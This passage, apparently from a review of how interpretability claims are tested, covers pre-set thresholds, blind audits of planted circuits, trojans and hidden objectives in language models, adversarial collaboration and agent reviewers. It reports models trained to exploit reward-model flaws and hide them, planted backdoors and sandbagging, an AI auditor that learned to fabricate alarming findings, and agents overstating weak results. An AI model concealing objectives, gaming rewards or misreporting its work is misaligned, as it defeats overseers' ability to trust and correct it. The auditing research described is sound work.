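Later papers have mostly used the benchmark to compare new methods with existing ones. Arora and colleagues reported that their method for scoring components had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) introduced a method that did about as well as existing ones. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared its method with a recent rival, Matryoshka Attribution, and found that most of the rival's lead on CPR came from circuits that exceeded the network's own performance. This refutation is useful, but it came from people promoting a competing method and used the public test set, which either side could have studied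 in advance.

### Numerical bars set in advance

A proposer can also set a test's passing score before seeing the result. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) did this with four numerical thresholds for an explanation of a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters. The network takes strings made of three kinds of bracket and outputs, at each position, the kind of bracket, its nesting depth and whether the string is still valid. The table shows how the explanation did on the original network and on four others trained from different random starting weights.

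| Bar | Threshold | Original network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: average KL divergence | below 0.0001 | 0.000174, missed | Three pass, one misses |
| Weights: largest mean squared difference | below 0.001 | 0, automatic | 0.26 to 0.30, all fail |
| Effects of patching parts: correlation between predicted and measured | above 0.99 | 0.9996, automatic | 0.52 to 0.69, all fail |
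| Damage from removing parts: correlation between predicted and measured | above 0.99 | 0.9997, automatic | The same measurement as the row above |

McCann reported the behavioural result as a miss, at 1.74 times the threshold, and did not relax the standard. McCann also explained that the three passes on the original network mean nothing, because the "explanation" there is the trained network itself with labels attached. Its weights match by definition, and the formula that predicts each part's effect is mathematically equivalent to measuring that effect.

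These passes became automatic because McCann kept the thresholds but changed other parts of the plan. McCann had originally planned to compile the explanation separately from hand-written code and to predict the effects with a faster approximation. On five trained networks, that approximation's correlations with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, so it would have missed the 0.99 threshold every time. McCann replaced it with the formula that cannot fail, and also cut the number of test samples from 100 million to 10 million. McCann discloses all these changes and defends them on technical grounds, but a threshold offers little protection if the proposer can still change what it applies to.

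Even the behavioural bar does not test the proposed mechanism, because McCann computed it by comparing the network's output with the correct answers. A score of 0.000174 means that the network gives the correct answer a geometric mean probability of about 99.98 per cent. Any other account of how the network reaches correct answers would get exactly the same score.

Either result was possible in the comparisons with the other networks. They showed that an account of one network's parts did not predict what the same parts do in another, although all five networks shared their input and output weights and behaved almost identically. McCann then proposed that the networks represent the same information in rotated coordinates. An SAE trained on one network did worse on another than predicting the average activation would, but a single rotation raised the share of variance it explained to between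 97.6 and 99 per cent. The same correction worked on nine independently trained language models, where the results ranged from 85 to 99 per cent.

One of McCann's controls weakens this result. Random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activations scored between 94 and 98 per cent on the small network, so a high score doesn't show that two networks share features. When McCann checked directly whether matching features were active on the same tokens in the language models, the average correlation after rotation was only 0.25 to 0.44.

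McCann did test whether the bars could reject a wrong model. In a decoy copy of the bracket network, blending the output weights for neighbouring depths made the behavioural score almost a thousand times worse. But the decoy gave wrong answers, so any accuracy test would have been enough to reject it. A refuter who reviewed the plan beforehand could have asked for a harder decoy that gives the right answers by a different mechanism. That decoy would have passed the behavioural bar.

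## Blind tests on networks whose answer is known

McCann built the decoy, designed the test and judged the result. A blind test splits these jobs between teams. One team builds a mechanism or a hidden behaviour into a network and keeps the answer secret, and another team tries to work out what was built. Nobody has an answer key for GPT-2 small, so disputes about its circuits turn into disputes about methods. When the mechanism is planted, an explanation can be checked against the known answer, so a wrong one fails even if nobody has a motive to attack it.

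How much the builders know depends on what they plant:

| What they plant | What they know | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| A program, compiled into the weights | Every step of the computation | Whether trained networks compute in a similar way |
| A circuit that training enforces | Which part should do which job | How strictly the network keeps to it |
| Labels that follow a secret rule | The rule | Whether the network learned the rule |
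| A behaviour, added by further training | What the network should do | Which parts make it do so |

### Compiled and semi-synthetic networks

*Tracr* (2023) introduced the program-to-transformer compiler that Miller's team used to study ablation. The paper compares ordinary interpretability research to developing a microscope with no familiar object to look at. It also says that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

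Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated many pairs of programs and compiled networks, and trained a model to recover the program from the weights. It recovered more than 30 per cent of the test programs exactly, and over 70 per cent of its answers computed the same function as the original. Two programs can compute the same function by different steps, as the two circuits for XOR did, so the 30 per cent is the safer measure of how often the model recovered the mechanism. The model was also trained on networks from the same compiler. Compiled weights are unusually tidy, and this training would not help it with a network that was not compiled.

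*InterpBench* (2024) offers a compromise, with 85 "semi-synthetic" transformers whose weights come from training. Its builders assign each part of a Tracr program's circuit to a part of a new network. During training, they swap activations between runs and penalise the network unless its output changes as the program requires. They also train the parts outside the circuit to have no effect on the output. One further network follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit from Wang's team.

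Anyone can download the answers to these collections, so the collections are blind tests only if someone withholds the answers. The answers can also be wrong, as Miller's team showed when they removed a connection from a Tracr answer key.

### A score that can reject the planted circuit

Researchers mostly use planted circuits to compare search methods. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used them to test the faithfulness score itself. They took the planted circuits of ten InterpBench networks and made altered copies of the same size, replacing from one connection up to 75 per cent of the connections. They did the same with four published circuits in pretrained language models: indirect objects, greater numbers, Python documentation and acronyms.

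Each circuit received two scores. The faithfulness score $F$ measured how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the full network's on 100 prompts. The behaviour score $Q$ was the share of answers that matched the full network's on 100 other prompts. (For greater numbers, $Q$ counted valid completions instead.) A pair of circuits is misranked when the better one, $B$, loses to the worse one, $W$, on faithfulness:

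$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

Under resample ablation, faithfulness misranked between 0.7 and 16.3 per cent of pairs of altered circuits, depending on the InterpBench network. Setting activations to zero was often far worse. On one network, it led faithfulness to rank the worse circuit higher in 71.7 per cent of comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered copy. In those misranked comparisons, the worse circuit's rate of agreement with the network's answers was on average 61 percentage points lower than the better circuit's.

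Geng's team then ran four automated search methods 30 times on each task. On the ten planted networks, circuits from a method called EAP-IG matched 99.7 to 100 per cent of the network's answers on average, while those from EAP, the simpler method it refines, matched 26 to 99.7 per cent. But EAP-IG's circuits also scored higher than the planted circuit on nine of the ten networks and tied on the tenth. The planted circuit is supposed to be the correct answer, so either these networks don't follow their planted circuits completely, or $Q$ measures something other than whether a method found them. A high $Q$ therefore shows that a method recovered the network's behaviour, but not necessarily its mechanism.

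In the pretrained models, faithfulness under resampling misranked between 13.2 per cent of pairs (for the method Edge-SP) and 24.4 per cent (for EAP-IG). Most of these mistakes were small, losing one or two percentage points of behaviour on average. With 100 test prompts and three substitute inputs for each, one point is about three answers out of 300, so some of the rankings might reverse on new prompts. $Q$ also relies on resample ablation, so a misranking is a disagreement between two imperfect measures.

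Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to ablation, which gives the circuit's remaining parts inputs they would not normally receive. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking, including on held-out prompts. Because they tried up to 50 random sets per pair, the result shows that signals outside the circuits can determine which circuit ranks higher, but not how often they are the main cause of a misranking.

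Across the search methods, faithfulness scores misranked 8.7 per cent of pairs in the planted networks and 18.0 per cent in the pretrained ones. The tasks and models differ too, so this is limited evidence about whether planted circuits resemble learned ones. Still, a researcher who had checked the score only on planted circuits would have overestimated its reliability on the pretrained networks.

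### Two puzzles from a critic

In February 2023, Stephen Casper published two trained networks and challenged readers to work out the secret rules behind their labels. Casper thought interpretability researchers kept choosing problems their methods could already solve, and wanted to set problems they had not chosen. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both within months. Casper reports in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that several other people got stuck.

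The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. Its rule compared each image with one particular picture. Images very close to that picture or very far from it belonged to one class, and those in between belonged to the other. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had developed detectors for the picture and "anti-detectors" for its opposite, and supported this with causal scrubbing. Casper had released the picture as a hint, which allowed someone else to find the rule by trying inputs, without looking inside the network. Finding the rule was therefore weaker evidence for interpretability than explaining the detectors.

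The second network, a one-layer transformer, was trained to label pairs of numbers according to an arbitrary series of arithmetic conditions. Casper had asked for the rule, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that nobody could extract it because the network had never learned it. The network seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby examples, and almost all of its computation took place in the vectors it assigned to the numbers before the first layer. Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk".

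Casper had planted a rule in the training data, but the solvers showed that the network had not learned the same rule. Their explanation was still incomplete, since nobody could say why the network made mistakes only near curved boundaries between the classes. Casper stresses that both were toy networks. But the roles were unusually well separated, because a sceptic set the problems without the solvers' input and the prize was a $1,500 donation to charity.

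A later contest added outside judges. Casper's group had planted 12 trojans in an image-recognition network, each a hidden trigger that causes a particular mistake. Entrants submitted pictures meant to reveal the triggers, and 100 people who had not seen the answers tried to identify each trigger from eight options. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the record to beat was 49 per cent correct, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Four entries succeeded, and one set a new record. An explanation could do well only if it helped people other than its proposer identify the trigger. However, the 12 triggers had already been published, so entrants could have tuned their pictures to the answers. A separate challenge used four secret triggers.

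### A hidden objective in a language model

The best-known blind audit of a language model took place in 2025. Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a chatbot to exploit fictional flaws in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models give higher scores to answers that recommend films. The chatbot also learned to hide what it was doing. Four teams of people then investigated it without knowing what it had been trained to do, and three found out. With only four teams, a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent would fit this result.

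The successful teams used SAEs among other techniques, so it is hard to tell how much interpretability contributed. The SAE had learned some of its features from the same documents that taught the chatbot about the flaws, so using it partly overlapped with reading the training data. Some ways of questioning the chatbot also exposed information about the flaws, one in 1.2 per cent of samples and another in 11.4 per cent. An auditor who sampled enough answers might have found the objective without examining the chatbot's internals.

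Those two rates come from *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B. The model also exploited five flaws that its later training had left out, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective rather than a list of habits. After the researchers trained it to conceal the objective, both ways of questioning it almost always failed, so the same objective, planted by slightly different training, was much harder to find from the outside.

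The replication used a standard SAE that had never seen the planted documents. One of its 20 most active features responded wherever the model exploited a flaw. But in the original Llama, that feature mainly responded to chemistry and other technical writing. The team recognised that the feature mattered because they knew the answer, so an auditor who didn't know it might have dismissed the feature. The team did not run a blind game, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped anyone.

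In May 2026, an Anthropic team returned to the original chatbot, using AI agents as auditors. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Agents that could read these descriptions found the root cause of the chatbot's behaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without the training data. This is better evidence that reading activations helps auditors. But the descriptions sometimes contain false details, and the team was testing its own method.

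### Fifty-six hidden behaviours

An audit with human teams can't be repeated once the teams know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with an AI agent so that they could run the same audit many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if a judge model found the hidden behaviour among the guesses.

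With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tools had a second model write many varied prompts, and raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent without using any of the model's internals. The effect of five tools that do use the internals, including SAEs, depended on how the team had trained the target:

| How the team planted the behaviour | How it trained the model to conceal it | Average change in success from internal tools |
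|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Examples of concealment | Up 6.7 points |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Examples of concealment | Less than 1 point |
| Documents describing the behaviour | Examples, plus a penalty for confessing | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Examples, plus a penalty for confessing | Down 3.8 points |

One of the five tools, meant to make the model more honest, did harm overall and pulls these averages down. Individual tools sometimes made a large difference. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, adding an SAE increased the agent's successes from 1 of 16 to 8 of 16, though two of the tools that write prompts reached 15 of 16.

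An auditor can also misunderstand correct evidence from a tool. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and one tool's summaries described exactly that, but the agents misread it as flattery. These figures therefore depend on the agent as well as the tools. Questioning a model is not always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game, with human teams, in which access to a model's outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

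Shone and Dunlap also tried audits in their second neuron study. They compared each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original, and built methods for searching the weights for the planted behaviour. They report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which a particular trigger sets off. Their first study had found that single neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, which would make such comparisons easier to interpret. The method needs a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared, which an auditor may not have if the behaviour emerged gradually.

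### Models with nothing to find

Every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behaviour, and the agent is not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. An auditor that always suspects something could score well under these rules and be useless in practice. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, and an auditor flags six of them along with 10 per cent of the other 990. Six of its 105 flags would be correct. If it flagged only 1 per cent of the other models, six of about 16 would be correct.

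Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found that an AI auditor rewarded for concerning results or for naming a planted behaviour learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and devoted half of the training to models with nothing planted. The auditor's score for audit quality rose to 72.7, above the 68.0 of a much larger model, and it scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false alarms. Rosu and Wang found that training on models with nothing planted was necessary to keep false alarms low.

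In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), a red team supplies pairs of models, one of which misbehaves, and a blue team has to work out which. The other model serves as a comparison, so a blue team that found every model suspicious would have no basis for choosing. The blue teams did receive hints about the misbehaviour, which auditors of a real model would not get.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble learned ones

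The main objection to all these tests is that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one a model picks up in ordinary training, or may take a different form inside the network. Further training on a narrow subject leaves readable traces in a model's activations, even when the model is reading unrelated text. Earlier work found that mixing unrelated data into the training makes these traces fainter.

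Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the objection. They used seven training methods to plant each of three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. A quirk is easier to detect in a model that shows it more often, so the team adjusted the training until nearly all the models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also excluded a group of models with the submarine quirk whose ordinary answers revealed it.

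The same quirk, appearing at about the same rate, was easy to find after some kinds of training and hard after others. In the most realistic method, the team worked the quirk into the data from a stage of the model's original training instead of adding a stage afterwards, which often made it harder to find. Quirks that a model had learned from another model's answers were usually much harder still to find. Apart from these two patterns, no training method made quirks consistently easier or harder to find across quirks, models and interpretability tools. Marking down every result on planted behaviours by a fixed amount therefore wouldn't correct for the problem.

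These models had about a billion parameters, and even the realistic method planted the quirk on purpose. Still, the study makes it hard to infer from success on one planted model that a tool will succeed on a naturally trained one. *AuditBench* also found that success varies with the type of model, with the average across tools ranging from 51.3 per cent on the easiest type to 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Failure on a planted model is somewhat better evidence of how a tool will do on a naturally trained one. If a tool can't find a behaviour that a model's developers planted by a method known to leave clear traces, there is little reason to trust it to find one that nobody planted.

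In return, blind tests provide a known answer against which to check an explanation. The agents that mistook growing enthusiasm for flattery had evidence and a plausible story. If nobody had known the right answer, their conclusion could have become a published finding, and a refuter would have had to argue about its interpretation. The mistake was obvious because the builders knew what they had trained the model to do.

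The builders can still make a test easy through their choice of training method, whether or not they mean to. They are also often close to the people whose tools are being tested. Marks, for example, helped run the original audit and took part in the replication, *AuditBench*, and the study of activation descriptions. Using the same target repeatedly makes results comparable, but tools can then become tailored to one group's way of planting behaviours. A judge could guard against this by having outsiders plant the same behaviour in several ways, adding some models with no planted behaviour, and not telling the auditors which models are which.

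## Adversarial collaboration: opponents who design the test together

Even without an answer key, a proposer and a refuter can test an explanation through what psychologists call adversarial collaboration. They design a study together, state beforehand which results would count against each of them, and publish the outcome jointly.

### Two disputes in psychology

In the 1980s Gary Latham found that helping to set their own goals made little difference to how well people performed, while Miriam Erez found that it mattered. *It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective from SIOP, a society of workplace psychologists, describes how they resolved the contradiction in a 1988 paper, with Edwin Locke as mediator. They went through each other's studies and found a difference in procedure that the published papers had left out. Latham's experimenters thanked people and told them the goal was difficult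 but attainable, while Erez's told them what score to reach and how long they had.

Latham and Erez each designed two experiments, which showed that differences in their instructions explained most of the disagreement. A goal assigned in a friendly way, with reasons, worked as well as one that people had helped to set, but a curt order did not. Both original findings were sound, because the two researchers had compared participation with different ways of assigning a goal.

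Daniel Kahneman, who coined the term, came to the method separately. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he traced it to a disagreement with his wife, Anne Treisman, over experiments they had run together. He disliked the usual exchange of critiques and replies, which he called "angry science", according to American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals*. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman presented the method as new in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), then apologised in an *Erratum* (2001) to Latham, Erez and Locke for missing their paper.

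Their dispute concerned Linda, an invented woman whose description makes her sound like a feminist. When people estimate how many of 100 women like her are bank tellers, they give a lower number than other people give for "bank tellers and feminists". This is logically impossible if the second group is part of the first. Kahneman thought people judge by resemblance to a stereotype. Ralph Hertwig thought some of them read "and" as adding the two groups together. He proposed the wording "bank tellers and are feminists" to rule out that reading, and predicted that the error would disappear, while Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data.

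| Average estimate, out of 100 | Experiment 1: one other category to judge | Experiment 2: no others | Experiment 3: five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank tellers" | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| joined with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| joined with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The initial experiment favoured Kahneman. Hertwig then proposed dropping the extra category, and the error vanished with "and are", as he had predicted. Kahneman proposed adding more categories and having people rank them, and the error came back. Each follow-up favoured the man who designed it, so a reader who saw only one would have drawn a one-sided conclusion. Neither man changed his theory, though each conceded that it covered less than he had thought. According to FORRT's entry on the 2001 study, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar et al., 2021) repeated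 part of that study with 1,032 people and again found the error for Linda and no support for Hertwig's explanation. It found no error for James, a second invented character.

Mellers and colleagues drew up rules from the experience, some of which they wished they had followed themselves:

- A colleague whom both sides trust acts as arbiter, settles disagreements and controls the data.
- Each side names results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and explains in advance how it would interpret unwelcome ones. The arbiter writes this down.
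- Everyone accepts that the initial study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more experiment.
- All of them publish one article. If they still disagree, they add separate discussions of a fixed length.
- If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter may publish with the other and explain what happened.
- The work follows deadlines, because delay breeds discord.

### Two theories of consciousness

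The largest test of adversarial collaboration comes from consciousness research, where researchers still consider more than 20 theories. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) describes a survey of over 400 experiments in which an experiment's design alone largely predicted which theory it would support.

Analysis adds room for disagreement, even among people with no theory to defend. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people and asked for a yes or no on nine hypotheses. No two teams analysed the data with the same sequence of steps. On one hypothesis, 84 per cent of teams answered yes, and on three others only about 6 per cent did. On the remaining five, between 21 and 37 per cent answered yes, so for those five a reader's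 conclusion would have depended on which team's paper they read. Conflicting answers often came from similar statistical maps, which means much of the disagreement arose late, when teams decided what counted as a yes.

The Cogitate consortium tried to fix both the design and the analysis in advance. It compared integrated information theory (IIT), developed by Giulio Tononi, with global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), developed chiefly by Stanislas Dehaene. IIT ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a network influence one another as a whole, and its supporters expect to find the relevant network mainly at the back of the brain. In GNWT, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, plays a central part. Tononi and Dehaene helped design the experiment and co-wrote its published plan, *An adversarial collaboration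 protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). Laboratories with no stake in either theory then collected and analysed the data.

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They recruited 256 people. 120 had fMRI scans, which locate brain activity well but respond slowly, and 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which is fast but less precise about location. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Everyone watched a series of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button when one of two chosen targets appeared. The images were easy to see, so neither side could blame a missing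 signal on a faint picture. The team tuned its methods on a third of the fMRI and MEG data and ran the final analysis on the rest.

| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the content of an experience? | At the back; adding the front does not help | The front carries it too | Both areas carried the category (face or object). The front carried almost nothing about which way a face was turned. Adding it did not help |
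| How does the brain maintain it? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | A burst at the front when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Some lasting activity at the back. One burst at the front, when the picture appeared |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | The front and the areas that recognise faces or objects, briefly | Neither, on the measure chosen in advance |

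The missing second burst was the worst result for GNWT. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern in the planned analysis. The team could detect such bursts, because the prefrontal cortex responded strongly when pictures appeared and some visual areas responded when they disappeared. The worst result for IIT was the lack of sustained synchrony. That evidence is somewhat weaker because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas the test required, but MEG did not show the synchrony either. A measure outside the original plan did show brief links between the prefrontal cortex and the recognition areas, as GNWT predicts.

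Some of the pass marks were lenient. A theory could pass the timing test on one feature of the picture, such as its category, even if it failed on the others. IIT passed even though only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was shown, and information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and published each side's interpretation alongside their own.

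### How the two sides responded

Kahneman, who advised the project's leaders, had warned them that adversaries do not change their minds. When the data go against them, he said, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they find ways to explain the result. When the team presented its findings in New York in June 2023, Melanie Boly, a supporter of IIT, told the audience that the results supported the theory's overall claim, and suggested that limited sampling might explain the missing synchrony. Dehaene suspected that people's minds had wandered before the pictures disappeared, so no second burst occurred. He also told Quanta Magazine that IIT had faced easier tests, because none of them covered its mathematical core.

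GNWT's supporters later gave the failed prediction less weight. *GNW theoretical framework*, a reply to the published results, counts the burst at the start as confirmation and gives the predicted window as 200 to 800 milliseconds after a picture appears, though the agreed window had been 300 to 500. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan a follow-up in monkeys and mice. They write that a burst at the end is "not a direct prediction" of GNWT, since it should occur only if the participant notices the picture disappear, and their pass criteria assign it only a "weak theoretical commitment". Tononi co-wrote this plan but Dehaene did not, so the wording may not be Dehaene's.

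Theorists are entitled to revise a theory after a bad result. But if they can treat a prediction as optional once it has failed, the failure counts little against the theory. The signed plan did not prevent this, but it lets anyone compare what the theory's supporters predicted before the experiment with what they say now.

At the New York event, the organisers showed the results as a chart of green and red marks, and IIT got more green. Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reports that press coverage treating IIT as a leading theory prompted Hakwan Lau and others to draft an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (Gomez-Marin and Seth, 2025) puts the number of academics who made that accusation at more than 100. The signatories worried that experiments had tested parts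 of IIT but not the theory as a whole, according to The Conversation's *Consciousness: why a leading theory has been branded pseudoscience*. A 2025 sequel, *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng), argued that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle.

Lau had a rival theory and had attended the 2018 workshop where the project began. The group never found predictions that would distinguish his theory from GNWT, so it deferred his theory to another collaboration. The rules applied only to the two sides that took part.

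### The nearest things in interpretability

Some proposers of interpretability claims have cooperated with their critics more loosely, as Conmy did with Miller's team and Meng and Bau did with Hase's. In both cases the critics designed the test and wrote the paper, and neither paper describes a prior agreement on which results would count against which side. Casper's two puzzles came closer to adversarial collaboration in one respect, because Casper announced what a solution had to contain before anyone tried. But the solvers had no say in the design, and Casper also judged the solutions.

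### An illustrative protocol for one circuit claim

The following protocol is an invented example, but it addresses a real open question about the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the circuit omits parts of the model that matter when the object is romantic, such as a ring. The proposer defends the circuit, the refuter defends that suspicion, and a judge accepted by both runs the tests.

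1. **Agreed statement.** "When GPT-2 small finishes a sentence about giving, the 26 published attention heads choose the name that occurs once, whatever the object, provided the MLPs are intact."
2. **Rival predictions.** The proposer expects the circuit to do equally well on romantic and neutral objects. The refuter expects it to do clearly worse on romantic ones.
3. **Interventions.** In the circuit test, the judge replaces every head outside the circuit with its value on a sentence that has three unrelated names but the same place and object. In the swap test, the judge leaves the whole network running and changes only the heads that supposedly report which name is repeated. Their values come from a copy of the sentence in which the other person does the giving. If the explanation is right, the network's answer should switch to the other name.
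4. **Data.** The judge writes 4,500 sentences with new names and wordings, gives both sides a third of them for practice, and seals the remaining 1,500 romantic and 1,500 neutral ones. Both sides hand over their final code before the judge opens the sealed set.
5. **A check on the test.** The refuter may submit a decoy, meaning the most convincing wrong circuit they can build. If it passes on the practice sentences, the two sides must write a harder test.
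6. **Pass marks.** Both sides sign these before the judge opens the sealed set:

| Test | Proposer wins | Undecided | Refuter wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit test: accuracy on neutral sentences minus accuracy on romantic ones | Under 3 points | 3 to 10 points | Over 10 points |
| Swap test: share of answers that switch on romantic sentences | Over 80% | 60 to 80% | Under 60% |

To pass the circuit test, the circuit must also get at least 90 per cent of the neutral sentences right, because a circuit that guessed at random would show no gap between the two kinds of sentence. With 1,500 independent sentences of each kind and accuracies between 85 and 95 per cent, chance would change the gap by only about two percentage points either way.

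7. **Publication.** All three publish one paper, whatever the result. If the proposer loses the circuit test, it will state that the 26 heads do not account for the network's choice of name when the object is romantic, and the proposer will add a note to the original paper. If the refuter loses, it will state that romantic objects are not a special weakness of the circuit. Each side may then design one further experiment, with a deadline.

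Suppose the circuit gets 96 per cent of the neutral sentences and 83 per cent of the romantic ones right, and the swap test switches 88 per cent of the answers on romantic sentences. The refuter would win the circuit test, and the proposer would win the swap test. Together they would report that the account of how the network chooses a name survived, but the list of heads is incomplete.

### Compared with critics working alone

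Cogitate took a lot of time and work. The Cogitate Consortium counts seven years from its start to publication. The paper had 41 authors, according to a press release on idw, and a second experiment was still unfinished. Much of the work was recruiting and scanning people, which isn't needed to test a circuit in a public model. There, the main extra work would be the negotiation between opponents. A critic working alone skips that and will usually finish sooner.

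Joint design is fairer to the proposer in that the two sides can clear up misunderstandings before publication. Latham and Erez discovered the difference in their instructions only by talking to each other. Similarly, a proposer could point out that a refuter had misread a head that works as half of an AND gate. But a proposer can also block the test by refusing to take part. Latham and his colleagues thought the method needed people who could admit to being wrong and did not dislike each other. Proposers with the shakiest claims have the least reason to accept an invitation, so a field that relied on consent would probably leave those claims untested. Mellers and colleagues hoped that scholars would come to feel obliged to accept, and that editors would require adversaries to collaborate before publishing separate critiques.

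Both sides may also prefer a test that poses little risk to their positions. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* argues that all three of Cogitate's predictions were fairly peripheral to the theories. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that a theorist could change the proposed brain areas and keep the mathematical core. For a circuit, the equivalent would be a low pass mark for average faithfulness, which the proposer could meet and the refuter could dismiss. The decoy in the illustration is meant to expose such a test. Critics working alone have no reason to choose a weak test, but they may test a stronger claim than the proposer made.

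Two opponents can also share a mistake. In the dispute over group operations, a third team found both earlier accounts incomplete. A contest between the two original teams might have ended with one of them winning. The judge could reduce this risk by inviting an outsider to propose a third explanation before the two sides sign their agreement.

Designing a test together is worth the effort when the two sides would interpret the same result differently. Makelov's team and the inventors of distributed alignment search, for example, disagreed about what patching a direction shows. Opponents don't need to collaborate if the refuter has a counterexample that anyone can rerun.

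## AI agents as proposers and refuters

Human opponents can take months to agree on a test, while AI agents now produce explanations far faster. Goodfire had agents write its neuron descriptions. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system whose agents take a topic, propose hypotheses, test them with a library of 32 interpretability methods, and revise the ones that fail. In a small language model, the system identified one attention head as tracking what other people believe. Disabling that head cut the model's accuracy at reporting someone's mistaken belief from 86 to 34 per cent.

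Claims like this need checking, and human reviewers were already overloaded. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) note in *The Story is Not the Science* that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received 1,420 papers in 2013 and 21,575 in 2025. They built an agent to take over some of the checking.

### Rerunning the experiments

MechEvalAgent reads a project's plan and code, reruns the experiments, and tests the finding on a new model or new data. Its developers gave it 30 interpretability projects. In ten of them, another agent had tried to replicate a known result, such as the indirect-object circuit. In another ten, an agent had investigated an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. Humans had written the remaining ten. MechEvalAgent checked each project three times against a 23-item checklist, and a project failed an item if it failed that item on any run.

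| Check | Projects that failed |
|---|---|
| Main results come with error bars or significance tests | 80% |
| Code runs without errors | 73% |
| Code computes what the project describes | 67% |
| Rerun gives the same numbers, within 5 per cent | 37% |
| Key choices and conclusions have a justification | 23% |
| Finding holds on another model in at least one example | 10% |
| Rerun supports the same conclusions | 3% |

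Ninety-three per cent of projects failed at least one reproducibility check. This figure overstates the problem, because the checks include untidiness such as repeated code, and agents often hit an error and fixed it in the next block. The rerun led to a different conclusion in only one project.

Some faults were serious, though. One agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its indirect-object circuit, but the circuit's margin was −4.2 per cent of the full network's, meaning that it scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. Another agent proposed a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts. A third reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The rerun on the full dataset gave a higher correlation of 0.72.

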